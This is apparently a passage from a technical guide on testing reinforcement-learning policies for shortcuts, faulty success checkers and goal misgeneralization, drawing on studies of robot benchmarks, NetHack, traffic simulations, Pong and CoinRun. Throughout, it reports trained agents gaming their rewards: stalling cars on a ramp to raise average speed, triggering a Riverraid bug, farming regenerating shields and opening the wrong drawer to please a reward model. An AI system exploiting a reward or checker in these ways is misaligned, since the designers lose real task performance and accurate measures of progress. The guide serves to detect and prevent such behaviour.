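An oracle that returns only "failed" does not show what the policy was following. Before running any tests, testers can list every feature that accompanied the goal in training and write down what a policy following each one would do differently. The table does this for a maze with yellow cheese in the top right corner and for a robot arm that must reach a red ball.

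| Task | Feature that accompanied the goal | Revealing test case | What a policy following the feature would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Top right corner | Cheese in another corner | Go to the top right and stay there |
| Maze | Yellow colour | White cheese, yellow block elsewhere | Go to the block |
| Maze | One sequence of moves | Same maze, new starting square | Repeat the moves and hit walls |
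| Arm | Red colour | Blue ball, red cube elsewhere | Reach for the cube |
| Arm | Middle of the table | Ball near the edge | Reach for the middle |

Each prediction can become its own predicate, such as "ends within 0.4 m of the top right corner and more than 2 m from the cheese". A failed episode that satisfies a predicate then supports the corresponding explanation. If two explanations predict the same behaviour in every planned test case, telling them apart requires another case where their predictions differ.

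A tester can find candidate features by checking which settings of the environment generator stayed fixed or varied together with the goal. Logged states can reveal others through correlations, such as the one between paddle and ball in Pong. The list will never be complete, so it needs a row for "none of these". That row will include failures caused by incompetence and by cues nobody thought of, so its episodes are the ones to watch on video.

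### When the checker is wrong

All of this assumes that the program implements the rule its designers intended. In November 2026, Song and colleagues published an audit of the success checkers in three simulated benchmarks for robot arms: RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. They looked for "phantom successes", where the checker accepts a run that does not satisfy the instruction, and "silent failures", where it rejects one that does.

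The SimAudit tool uses a language model to write down what the instruction requires and, separately, what the checker's code accepts. The model then proposes up to four states per task where the two might differ and predicts the checker's verdict on each. For each state, it writes a short program that tries to create that state in the unmodified simulator, using realistic robot movements where possible. Finally, a separate model examines images from several cameras, without seeing the code, and judges whether the checker's verdict is wrong.

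SimAudit proposed 568 candidates for 142 tasks. The checker gave the predicted verdict in 183 cases. The visual review rejected about two-thirds of these, often because the state could arise only if the program teleported an object into place, or because the checker's verdict was reasonable after all. Removing duplicates left 61 defects in 49 tasks: 40 phantom successes and 21 silent failures. Two human annotators confirmed all 61 and found no real defects in a sample of 50 rejected candidates. Reading the code therefore helped find possible defects but was not a reliable way to confirm them.

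| Cause | Example | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | "Shake bottle" accepts a bottle that the robot only lifts | 17 |
| Proxy signal | An object counts as released once the gripper receives the command to open, even if it still holds the object | 16 |
| Unstated requirement | The robot picks up two bottles as instructed, but fails because they are not at the centre of the table | 15 |
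| Loose geometry | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it | 10 |
| Transient success | A stack of blocks counts as built while it is toppling | 3 |

Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers and scored the same episodes with both versions. These are some of the results:

| Policy | Benchmark | Original success rate | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | RoboTwin 2.0 | 93.1% | 90.0% |
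| π0.5 | RoboTwin 2.0 | 46.2% | 42.3% |
| GR00T N1.5, 30% of training data | RoboCasa365 | 37.7% | 33.8% |
| Rex-M1 | RoboDojo | 35.5% | 40.0% |
| VPP | RoboDojo | 30.0% | 39.1% |

The ranking of policies stayed the same on all three benchmarks. The biggest change, for VPP, came from only ten of 110 episodes. On RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, the rescoring covered only tasks with known defects, so those changes overstate the effect on the full benchmarks.

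Errors on single tasks can also be much larger than the average. In "click bell", the original checker counted an attempt as a success when the gripper stopped just above the bell, because the simulator reported contact across an air gap. After the repair, X-VLA's success rate on this task fell from 95 to 20 percent and π0.5's fell to zero, while LingBot-VA's did not fall. A tester relying on the original checker would have reached the wrong conclusion about whether two of these three policies had learned to press the bell.

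### Valid stops scored as failures

Navigation checkers can make the opposite mistake and fail an agent that has found its target. In object-goal navigation, an agent must find any object of a named category, and the checker compares its final position with viewpoints that people or programs have marked in advance. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stopped in front of a television but failed because nobody had marked that television, and the nearest accepted viewpoint was 17.96 m away. Another agent stopped beside a kitchen island with the correct sink in view, but the accepted viewpoints were on other sides, and the nearest was 1.61 m away.

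The researchers reviewed 63 failures by Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model acting as the navigator, and classed 39 as cases where the target was visible. Some of those 39 stops may still have been invalid, because an agent can see an object from across a room. The review also relied on a model, with no independent human check.

In their human results for one benchmark, a volunteer succeeded in 43 percent of episodes with a threshold of 0.1 m, 79 percent with 0.25 m and 85 percent with 1 m. The volunteer's own estimate was above 95 percent. A tester who saw only the 43 percent figure might have looked for a shortcut that did not exist.

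### Why a reward needs a stricter checker

Several of the policies that Song and colleagues rescored, including π0.5, X-VLA, Evo-1, GR00T N1.5 and VPP, learned by imitating recorded demonstrations. Their training did not reward them for passing the checker, so it did not push them towards exploiting its errors. The audit therefore shows how often such policies trigger a defect by accident. A policy trained on the checker's verdict could trigger defects far more often.

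This kind of training is already common. Wan and colleagues describe SimpleVLA-RL and RIPT-VLA, two methods that improve robot policies by reinforcement learning, using the simulator's success check as the reward. They argue that a checker used to rank finished policies needs good average accuracy, while one used as a reward must have no errors that training can find and exploit. If a checker wrongly accepts one ordinary episode in a thousand, a ranking will hardly change, but reinforcement learning can make what the policy did in that episode its usual behaviour.

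Wan and colleagues say that researchers have so far shown this effect with final-outcome checkers for language models, not for robot policies. The robot arm that flipped a block instead of stacking it suggests that the effect can occur in robots too.

### Testing a checker before trusting it

1. Write down what the instruction requires without looking at the code. Then write down what the code accepts, and turn every difference into a test case.

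2. Run the checker on correct episodes that differ from one another. Approach the goal from each side, use every valid object and turn symmetrical objects around. Expert demonstrations are a good start, but they usually show only one way to succeed.

3. Run it on near misses, such as an arm that hovers over its target, an agent that passes the goal without stopping and a stack that is about to fall. Include a policy that does nothing.

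4. Measure the physical state instead of a stand-in for it. To check whether a gripper has released an object, read the contact forces and not the last command. Let episodes continue after the first success, and require the condition to last. Song and colleagues chose one second.

5. Vary each threshold and report how the success rate changes. If a small change matters a lot, look at the episodes near the boundary.

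6. Have people label random samples of accepted and rejected episodes, using a camera view that the checker and the reward do not use. Report the two error rates separately, with the size of each sample. If the checker accepts a share s of episodes, a share a of those acceptances is wrong and a share b of its rejections is wrong, the corrected success rate is s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b. For π0.5 on RoboTwin 2.0, this gives 0.462 × 0.898 + 0.538 × 0.016 = 0.423, which matches the rate after repair.

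7. If the checker also supplies the reward, keep other checkers out of training. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the first and last versions of the policy with both, then dividing the gain under the unused checkers by the gain under the training checker. A ratio near 1 means that the improvement is real, and a ratio near 0 suggests that the policy has mainly learned to satisfy its own checker.

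8. Save every state that exposed an error and rerun the checker on all of them after each change to its code. Rerun the correct episodes too, because a repair can make the checker too strict.

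## What to measure while the policy trains

Automatic checks can run while a policy is still training. If a shortcut appears two hours into a two-day run, a suitable measurement can reveal it then. The developers can stop the run, correct the environment and go back to the last good checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy's parameters). People usually watch the return during training, but it is poorly suited to detecting shortcuts.

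### Why a rising return is a weak alarm

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game in which a player must descend through about 50 levels, take an amulet and carry it back to the surface. Winning is so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would have almost nothing to learn from, so developers usually reward increases in the in-game score. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) explains that early in the game this score depends mostly on killing monsters and descending levels.

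Dharna and colleagues describe how many high-scoring agents in the 2021 NetHack Challenge "camped" on the early levels and killed monsters there instead of going deeper. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, the organisers' report (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), adds that staying on these levels protected weak characters but probably contributed to the many deaths from starvation, because an agent that doesn't explore runs out of food. The winning entry had a median score of 5,300, while human players who won the game averaged 6.98 million.

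Dharna and colleagues say the NetHack agents learned to stay on the top levels. But Hambro and colleagues call this behaviour an "intentional restriction", and programs without neural networks took the top three places in the competition, so people may have designed some of it. The example is therefore better evidence of a problem with the score than of what agents learn through reinforcement learning. An agent could raise its score on those levels without getting closer to winning, which a log of the deepest level reached would have shown. For this reason, *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports a separate measure of progress beside the NetHack score.

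The return rises whenever training works, whatever the policy has learned. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in guidance drawn from a workshop of 25 specialists. For a policy that defends a computer network, it recommends using the simulator's records to track how often attacks occur, which machines they hit and what kind they are.

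### How proxy and true reward came apart

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) carried out an early systematic study of this gap in four environments: highway traffic, the response to a Covid outbreak, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. In nine experiments, they trained policies on a flawed proxy reward and measured a true reward not used in training. They made the policies more capable mainly by enlarging their networks, but also by training them longer or giving them finer control of actions or better observations.

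The true reward fell as capability grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the fall was sudden. In one traffic task, the policy controlled cars joining a highway, and the proxy reward was average speed instead of average journey time. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This kept the many cars already on the highway moving fast, which raised the average speed, but the average journey time also rose because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

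This change was hard to predict from the results for the smaller networks, and a check that only extrapolates a trend would have missed it.

The correlation between proxy and true reward was not a reliable warning either. Pan and colleagues measured it over 30 episodes per policy and found that it was usually still positive when the policy exploited the proxy. It was weaker late in training than at the start, but still high. A tester should therefore plot the true outcome itself, not just check that it correlates with the reward.

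### Outcomes kept out of the reward

The most useful metric is usually a direct measure of what the designers wanted, taken from the simulator and never given to the training algorithm. But one such measure may not be enough. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes policies whose success rate rose while a specific kind of failure became more common.

A robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Some policies trained on rewards from Robometer or RoboReward-8B, two models that score a robot's behaviour from camera images, and others trained on the simulator's measure of task completion. The researchers classified every episode using the simulator's joint and contact data. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of episodes and opened the wrong drawer without completing the task in 14.1 percent.

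| Reward used in training | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A team that logged only success would have seen a normal, improving run. The effect also carried over to a real robot, where policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 percent of trials, compared with 10.0 percent for those trained on task completion, with 120 trials per reward.

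The usual test of a reward model also failed to reveal the problem. Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54 percent. In most failures the arm achieved little, and these were easy to score correctly.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises departures from the initial policy. If p(τ) is the initial probability of an episode τ, r(τ) its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives that episode the probability:

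p′(τ) ∝ p(τ) × exp(r(τ) / β)

When the penalty is strong, the share pₖ of episodes with outcome k changes by approximately:

Δpₖ ≈ pₖ × (r̄ₖ − r̄) / β

Here r̄ₖ is the average reward for outcome k and r̄ is the average over all episodes. A failure therefore becomes more common if its average reward is above r̄, even when successes score higher. If an outcome can replace only some of the other episodes, r̄ should be the average over only those episodes.

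Before training, testers can run the initial policy, sort its failures by type and see which types score above the episodes they compete with. Luo and colleagues used this comparison to predict which of three layouts in a block-stacking task would cause trouble. In that layout, the share of episodes in which the robot stacked the wrong block rose from 20 to 69 percent with training. The share did not rise in the other two layouts.

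An outcome can also change for reasons other than a shortcut. An arm that is just starting to control its gripper will open more drawers of every kind. Testers can account for this with a control run that uses the same starting policy and training budget but a trusted reward, as in the last row of the table. They can log outcomes that are easy to measure in every episode and run a larger, fixed set of test cases at each checkpoint. Luo and colleagues used 512 test cases for each drawer experiment.

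### The separate terms of the reward

Many rewards are weighted sums, such as progress minus penalties for energy use and collisions. The total can rise while one term gets worse. In one of Pan and colleagues' traffic tasks, the penalty for changing lanes was too small, so extra lane changes would hardly show in a log of the weighted total but would be clear from a plain count.

A reward term may also need splitting further. Dharna and colleagues describe StarCraft II agents that earned reward for damaging an enemy's health or shields. Some enemies' shields regenerate, so the agents let the shields recover and attacked again instead of killing the enemies. Total damage would look excellent on a graph, but separate lines for shield damage, health damage and enemies killed would show that the damage was not leading to victories.

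The simulator already calculates each reward term at every step, so a tester can record the sum of each term in every episode with almost no extra computation. Both the weighted and unweighted values are worth keeping. A shift between terms doesn't prove that the policy has found a shortcut. For example, a walking robot uses more energy once it stops falling over, and a change in the reward weights can alter every curve at once.

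### The gap between training and held-out layouts

A held-out layout is one that the policy never trains on. If success is 95 percent on training mazes and 60 percent on new ones, the policy has probably memorised something about the training set. A shortcut that also works in the new mazes does not produce this gap, so two held-out sets are useful, one from the same generator as the training mazes and one in which suspected cues no longer accompany the goal.

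A gap between success rates on training and held-out layouts can come from differences in difficulty or from chance, without any memorisation. If both rates are near 90 percent and each comes from 100 episodes, the standard error of their difference is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or about 4 percentage points, so a gap of less than 8 points is within normal noise. Using the same layouts at every checkpoint makes changes easier to see. Twenty to fifty evaluations spread across a run are usually enough to show roughly when a gap opened.

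### Action entropy, episode length and value error

Action entropy measures how unpredictable a policy's choices are. For a policy that chooses among |A| actions in state s, a version scaled from 0 to 1 is:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s) / log |A|

A normalised entropy of 0 means the policy always picks the same action in a given state, and 1 means it picks at random. If entropy collapses early, the policy may have settled into a narrow routine before exploring the task.

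*RLInspect* (Kalra, Singh and Jose, 2024), which describes a tool for monitoring training, calculates entropy on a fixed set of states. This is sensible, since the average can otherwise change just because the policy has moved to a different part of the environment. In the paper's example, an agent learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Entropy rose from about episode 650, and the policy began to change more between updates. At around the same time, the gradients (the signals that adjust the network) almost vanished and the rewards became more erratic. The rise in entropy was therefore a sign of a training failure rather than a shortcut.

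Kalra and colleagues argue that entropy should approach zero as training converges. Near-zero entropy would not show that the policy learned the right task, because a policy that steers the CoastRunners boat in circles around the lagoon could have entropy as low as one that steers it to the finish.

Episode length can reveal a policy that stalls to collect repeated rewards or ends episodes early to avoid penalties. But episodes also get shorter when a policy finishes the task faster, and evaluation rules can affect their length. Hambro and colleagues found that some NetHack entries ended their episodes after reaching a certain score to avoid running out of time. Plotting length separately for successes and failures makes the cause of a change easier to find.

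Value error requires a critic, a second network in many training methods that predicts future reward. With V(s) as its prediction in state s, r as the next reward and γ as the discount factor, the error at one step is:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A burst of large positive errors means that the policy is getting more reward than the critic predicted. This can happen when the policy discovers an exploit, when it discovers the correct solution, or after the environment changes. The error shrinks as the critic learns to predict the new reward, so a low error is weak evidence of whether the reward is legitimate. All three metrics use data that training already produces, so it makes sense to log them at every update.

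### Contacts, energy and joint limits

Physical quantities are useful because a robot that earns its reward in the wrong way often moves differently from one that does the task.

| Quantity | What it can reveal | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact time for each pair of bodies | A walker that slides on its hips, or an arm that pushes with its elbow | Rougher ground or differently shaped objects |
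| Peak contact force | An object knocked into place instead of set down | Heavier objects or faster movement |
| Energy used per metre | Shaking or thrashing that happens to move the robot forward | Slopes, loads or a higher target speed |
| Share of time at joint limits | An arm that braces against its own stops | Targets near the edge of its reach |
| Distance travelled | A policy that survives by staying still | Shorter episodes |

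Pan and colleagues' Riverraid experiment illustrates the last row. Each policy flew a plane and earned reward for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some policies learned to trigger a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, which earned them a high reward. A plot of distance travelled would have shown the problem at once.

These quantities need recording at every simulation step, but the log can store a summary for each episode. The summary should include the maximum as well as the average, because one violent collision hardly affects an average over 1,000 steps. Distance travelled can reveal impossible routes, such as a path through a wall.

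### How well automatic detectors work

A program can combine several metrics and flag suspicious policies or episodes. Pan and colleagues tested a simple form of this. They started with a trusted policy that people had judged acceptable. They then ran an unknown policy and, at regular steps, measured the distance between the two policies' action probabilities in the same state. They used the average or range of these distances over an episode as an anomaly score.

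Each percentage below is the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy scored higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. Both columns use the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies tested (problematic) | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
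| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Covid response, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 59.5% | 88.1% |

No detector worked well everywhere, and these samples are small. Pan and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that trigger an alarm). The best F1 score in the first row was 0.824. Flagging all ten policies would give the same score, since precision would be 0.7 and recall would be 1, and 2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) = 0.824.

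Comparing actions can also be misleading because, as *Correlated Proxies* points out, a small change of action in one state can lead to very different states later in a long task. In the glucose task, policies with similar action probabilities produced very different glucose levels in the patient. The paper found that penalising differences in visited states prevented reward hacking more consistently than penalising differences in actions. A detector should therefore compare the states that policies visit as well as their actions.

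*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) introduces six detectors and tests them on Atari games, simulated robots, grid mazes and purpose-built environments. One detects changes in the ratio of proxy reward to true performance, and another detects a drop in the correlation between them. Others flag unusual action sequences, reward patterns or scores, or tampering with the reward calculation.

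Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3 percent of them. Together, the detectors had a precision of 78.4 percent and a recall of 81.7 percent. The paper does not give a false-alarm rate, but these figures imply one:

0.817 × 0.213 × (1 − 0.784) / 0.784 / (1 − 0.213) ≈ 0.06

About 6 percent of normal episodes triggered an alarm. Raising the detectors' confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 increased precision to roughly 85–90 percent but cut recall to 65–70 percent. The system detected hacking an average of 12.3 episodes after it began and increased computation by 4.2 percent.

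These results are encouraging, but the two detectors that contributed most automatically compare reward with a measure of true performance, which someone still has to define.

The timing results also help determine how often to check. Hacking developed gradually in 67 percent of cases, over 200 episodes or more. In 24 percent it developed within 10 to 20 episodes, and in 9 percent it came and went. A check every 500 episodes would find most of the gradual cases but could miss an intermittent one.

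### Measuring attention to each object

Saliency maps are hard to monitor as pictures, but a program can turn them into numbers. *Revealing the learning process in reinforcement learning agents through attention-oriented metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) does this with a method called ATOMs, tested on agents that learned Pong from images.

The calculation works as follows:

1. Let the agent play ten episodes. From these, choose 200 frames in which all the objects are visible and at least 10 pixels apart, and label the objects automatically.
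2. For each frame, start from the network's output for an action and work backwards, dividing that output among the neurons that contributed to it. This technique is called layer-wise relevance propagation.
3. In the last layer before the output, keep the neurons that account for 90 percent of the relevance.
4. For each of these neurons, continue back to the image. The result is a relevance map, which gives every pixel a share of the neuron's activity.
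5. Average each neuron's map over the pixels of each object, then combine the neurons.

The attention paid to object g is:

h(g) = (1 / |X|) × Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) × R̄ₖ(x, g)

Here X is the set of frames, Rₖ(x) is the relevance of neuron k to the action in frame x, and R̄ₖ(x, g) is the average relevance of object g's pixels to that neuron, excluding pixels with zero relevance. Suppose one frame has two relevant neurons, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the ball's averages are 0.5 and 0, its attention score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If the paddle's averages are 0.1 and 0.5, its score is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26.

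A companion metric measures attention to combinations of objects, such as the ball and the agent's paddle. It adds up the weights of neurons that respond to every object in the combination and to nothing else. A neuron counts as responding to an object if that object has more than a quarter of the relevance of the neuron's most relevant object.

Beylier and colleagues trained 50 agents on each of three versions of Pong. The first was the normal game, and the second added a distractor ball that didn't affect the score. In the third, the agent gained a point for hitting the extra ball and lost one for missing it. Agents paid most attention to the scoring ball in the first two versions, and slightly more to the extra ball in the third. But agents trained with the distractor still paid it some attention.

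To test whether this affected behaviour, the researchers created 100 situations in which both balls reached the agent's side together, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. Agents trained with the distractor sometimes went for it, although they had achieved the best possible score in training. Ordinary play had not penalised this weakness enough to remove it.

Across the two versions of the game with two balls, agents that paid relatively more attention to a ball also hit it more often, but the results formed two clusters, one for each version. This shows that ATOMs can distinguish the two kinds of training. It is weaker evidence that the metric can predict which of two agents with the same training will chase the distractor.

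Beylier and colleagues followed ten agents per version during training and found that attention developed in a consistent order. It was scattered at first, then settled on the ball or balls, then extended to the opponent and finally to the agent's own paddle. The last phase coincided with a marked rise in the score. A run that departs from this order may deserve a closer look, although the researchers did not test this as a warning sign.

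ATOMs needs labelled objects and works best when there are few of them, because each extra object doubles the number of possible combinations. Measuring at every update is too slow, so Beylier and colleagues measured at intervals, chosen for each game according to how soon the score began to rise. Like the saliency maps it is based on, ATOMs does not show how the policy uses an object, so a tester who sees unexpected attention should then run a behavioural test like the one with two balls.

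### Probe tasks on saved checkpoints

A probe task is a short, scripted test case that isolates one ability and has its own success predicate. For the maze agent, one probe might place the cheese two squares to the left, and another might place it behind a single wall. For a robot arm, separate probes could test reaching an object, grasping it and letting go. A program runs every probe on each saved checkpoint, with learning switched off and the same random seeds each time.

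The results record what the policy could do at each stage of training. If success on the full task rises while success on the "let go" probe stays at zero, the policy may be exploiting the checker's definition of a release. A policy can also fail a probe because the probe looks unlike anything in training, so each probe needs at least one reference policy that passes it. Twenty probes with 20 episodes each add 400 short episodes per checkpoint, which is practical in most simulators.

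Probes are especially useful when the training signal is far removed from the task. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes how DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group trained agents to follow typed instructions in a simulated playroom, mainly by imitating people. Validation loss, a natural metric for such training, measures how badly the agent predicts human actions in recordings it has not trained on. But the agents choose 15 actions per second, and in most of the recorded steps the person did nothing. An agent can predict these pauses and still miss the few actions that complete the task.

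Validation loss can also penalise a correct action. In one recording, a person asked for the object next to a magenta table, probably meaning a toy aeroplane. The other player lifted a keyboard, also next to the table, and the episode counted as a success. An agent that lifted the aeroplane would have followed the instruction equally well, despite matching the recording less closely. A probe with a success predicate would count either choice as a success. DeepMind's group used a range of behavioural tests, including human ratings, and found that agents behaved better with interactive training than with imitation of actions alone.

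### Setting an alarm threshold

An alarm threshold should depend on how much a metric varies in healthy runs. The best way to measure this variation is to use control runs with a trusted reward, different training seeds and otherwise identical settings. A single threshold for all of training is often too crude because high entropy, for example, is normal at the start but suspicious near the end. It helps to measure how far each value is from what is typical at that stage.

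Repeated checks cause many false alarms. If ten metrics each have a 1 percent chance of crossing their threshold at each of 100 checkpoints, a healthy run will produce ten false alarms on average. A simple solution is to set each metric's threshold at the largest deviation it reaches at any point in any control run. With n control runs, a new healthy run has a probability of 1 / (n + 1) of crossing that threshold. Nineteen control runs give a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per run, and four give 20 percent. With several metrics, these rates can add up.

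The threshold also needs a test on runs with a known shortcut, to measure how often it catches the fault and how late. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of language models, offers a useful way to score timing. If hacking began somewhere between training steps L and U, and the alarm came at step t, the error is:

d = max(L − t, 0, t − U)

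General-purpose coding agents in that study often recognised that hacking had occurred but placed its start much too early or too late. For a control policy, late detection wastes more training and leaves fewer clean checkpoints to return to.

An alarm is less likely to be correct when the fault is rare. With the recall Shihab and colleagues report and the false-alarm rate their results imply, 78 percent of alarms are correct when 21.3 percent of episodes involve hacking, but only about 12 percent are correct when 1 percent of episodes do. When hacking is that rare, an alarm should trigger a closer inspection rather than an automatic shutdown.

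### Why choosing checkpoints uses up a metric

Developers often keep the checkpoint that scores best on some held-out metric. This is reasonable, but the winning score is too high as an estimate of the checkpoint's true performance. Suppose 20 checkpoints each have a true success rate of 80 percent, and the team tests each one on its own random set of 50 episodes. By luck alone, the best of them will score about 90 percent. On a new set of episodes, it would score about 80 percent.

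Testing on new episodes does not solve the whole problem, because choosing policies by their score can also favour a shortcut. If a policy without a shortcut scores 90 percent on the metric and one with a shortcut scores 95, the team will keep the second, and more episodes will only confirm its higher score. The metric has then become part of the process that produced the policy, as it also does when developers use it to tune settings, decide when to stop training or redesign the reward. Adding a detector to the reward is the extreme case, since the policy then learns to avoid the detector, as Pan and colleagues warn.

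A team therefore needs to keep some outcomes and test cases out of all these decisions. It should use them only once, in the final evaluation, after choosing the checkpoint. If the developers then change the reward because of the result, they will need a new set for the next policy.

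## Separating the goal from the cues that accompany it

A cue-crossing test puts the goal and a proxy cue in different places and records which one the policy reaches. For the mouse trained with its cheese always in the top right corner, this means moving the cheese elsewhere.

### Building the test

1. Start with the list of features that accompanied the goal in training, described earlier, and add the background, the camera angle and the agent's usual path. Pooled robot data needs particular care. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces shortcuts to datasets assembled from smaller collections, each with little variety and unlike the others, so that irrelevant features come to identify the task.

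2. Build test cases in which following the cue leads away from the goal. Moving the goal isn't always enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a maze "non-distinguishing" if every optimal way of pursuing the proxy is also an optimal way of pursuing the true goal. Cheese halfway along the only route to the corner makes such a maze, because the mouse runs into it either way.

3. Cross all the suspected cues with the goal together, then one at a time. Suppose a robot's correct target always went with both a cup colour and a background. If the tester changes only the cup, a policy that follows the background still passes.

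4. Record whether the policy reached the goal first, the cue first, or neither before the time limit.

5. Add two controls. Run the policy in the same new layouts with goal and cue together, to check that it can still move competently there. Then hide the goal from the policy's view, to measure how often it reaches the goal by accident.

### An invented maze example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester has five policies, all trained with the cheese in the top right corner. Each policy runs 200 episodes in new mazes with the cheese in that corner (the control condition). It also runs 200 episodes in the same mazes, from the same starting squares, with the cheese placed randomly elsewhere (the crossed condition).

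| Policy | Control: reaches the cheese | Crossed: cheese first | Crossed: corner first | Crossed: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| B | 97% | 12% | 85% | 3% |
| C | 96% | 12% | 8% | 80% |
| D | 41% | 12% | 19% | 69% |
| E | 97% | 50% | 46% | 4% |

Policies B, C and D all have a success rate of 12 percent in the crossed condition, but they have different faults.

Policy B has learned the wrong goal. It navigates unfamiliar mazes skilfully but ends up in the corner. In a further 200 episodes with the cheese invisible, it still crosses the cheese's square 11 percent of the time, so the 12 percent rate at which it reaches visible cheese is probably accidental.

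Policy C can solve these mazes when the cheese is in the corner, but when the cheese is elsewhere, it usually reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. It may fail because the picture is unfamiliar, or it may be following a third cue. The tester should look at where its failed episodes end. If most of them end in one spot, that spot suggests another cue to test.

Policy D fails more than half the time even in the control condition. It may favour the corner, but it navigates too badly for the test to show much about its goal. It needs easier mazes or more training first.

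Policy E follows both the cheese and the corner. The tester can sort its episodes by distance to each, or map the results by position. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested policies on 122 mazes with the same walls and starting square but the cheese in a different place in each. They coloured each square by the return the policy earned when the cheese was there. Such a map can show that a policy finds the cheese only in one part of the maze.

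Policy A passes, but only against the corner. It may still be following the colour yellow.

With 200 episodes, each percentage has a margin of error of at most about 7 points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200)), which is small enough to tell these patterns apart. A tester who had only the success rates could identify D by its poor control result but could not tell B from C.

### CoinRun and the first maze experiments

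Experiments by Langosco and colleagues made this kind of test well known. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the far right still ran there after the coin was moved. The behaviour was consistent across ten training seeds.

The researchers counted failures through incompetence, where an agent died or got stuck, separately from competent pursuit of the wrong goal, where it missed the coin and reached the end. They also measured how often an agent would pick up a coin it couldn't see. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it slightly less often than they would have if they couldn't see it, so the coin may have had some effect on them.

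Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Randomizing its position in only 2 percent of levels greatly reduced wrong-goal failures, and doing so in more levels reduced them further.

Every level ends at a wall, so an agent that runs to the end might be heading for the wall or just moving right. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going, so it had learned to move right. But the critic predicted the most future reward just before the wall, so a tester who inferred the policy's goal from the critic would have wrongly concluded that the agent was heading for the wall.

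In the maze experiment, the researchers also varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, so the corner did not always mark its exact location. Agents kept using location until the region was quite large. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines one of these agents, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. Like policy E, it went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

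A test can also separate the goal from the cue by changing how many of each there are instead of where they are. In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opened chests earned reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the edge of the screen.

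### An apparent preference for colour over shape

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 episodes, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. This result is consistent with the agent having learned to go to yellow things, but does not prove it.

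Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result by training over 1,000 agents and testing them in over 10 million episodes. They first found that the comparison was flawed because the gem was easier to see than the line. The game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20 percent of the time.

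They built a smaller maze with redesigned objects in pure colours and no dead ends, so that neither object could block the way to the other. This also cut training from about 40 hours of GPU time to 40 minutes, which made it practical to repeat the experiment with 100 training seeds. They tested every agent in the same 1,000 new mazes and measured competence by episode length, which averaged 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. Agents stepped on an invisible object about 20 percent of the time on the way to a visible one, so the researchers counted an 80 percent preference as complete.

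Most agents chose the yellow gem over the red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, even though the agents differed only in their training seed.

The agents behave this way because they receive each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is bright in the red and green grids and dark in the blue one, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either red or green. An agent that relies on red barely detects a green line and goes to the yellow gem. One that relies on green can detect both objects and may choose the line.

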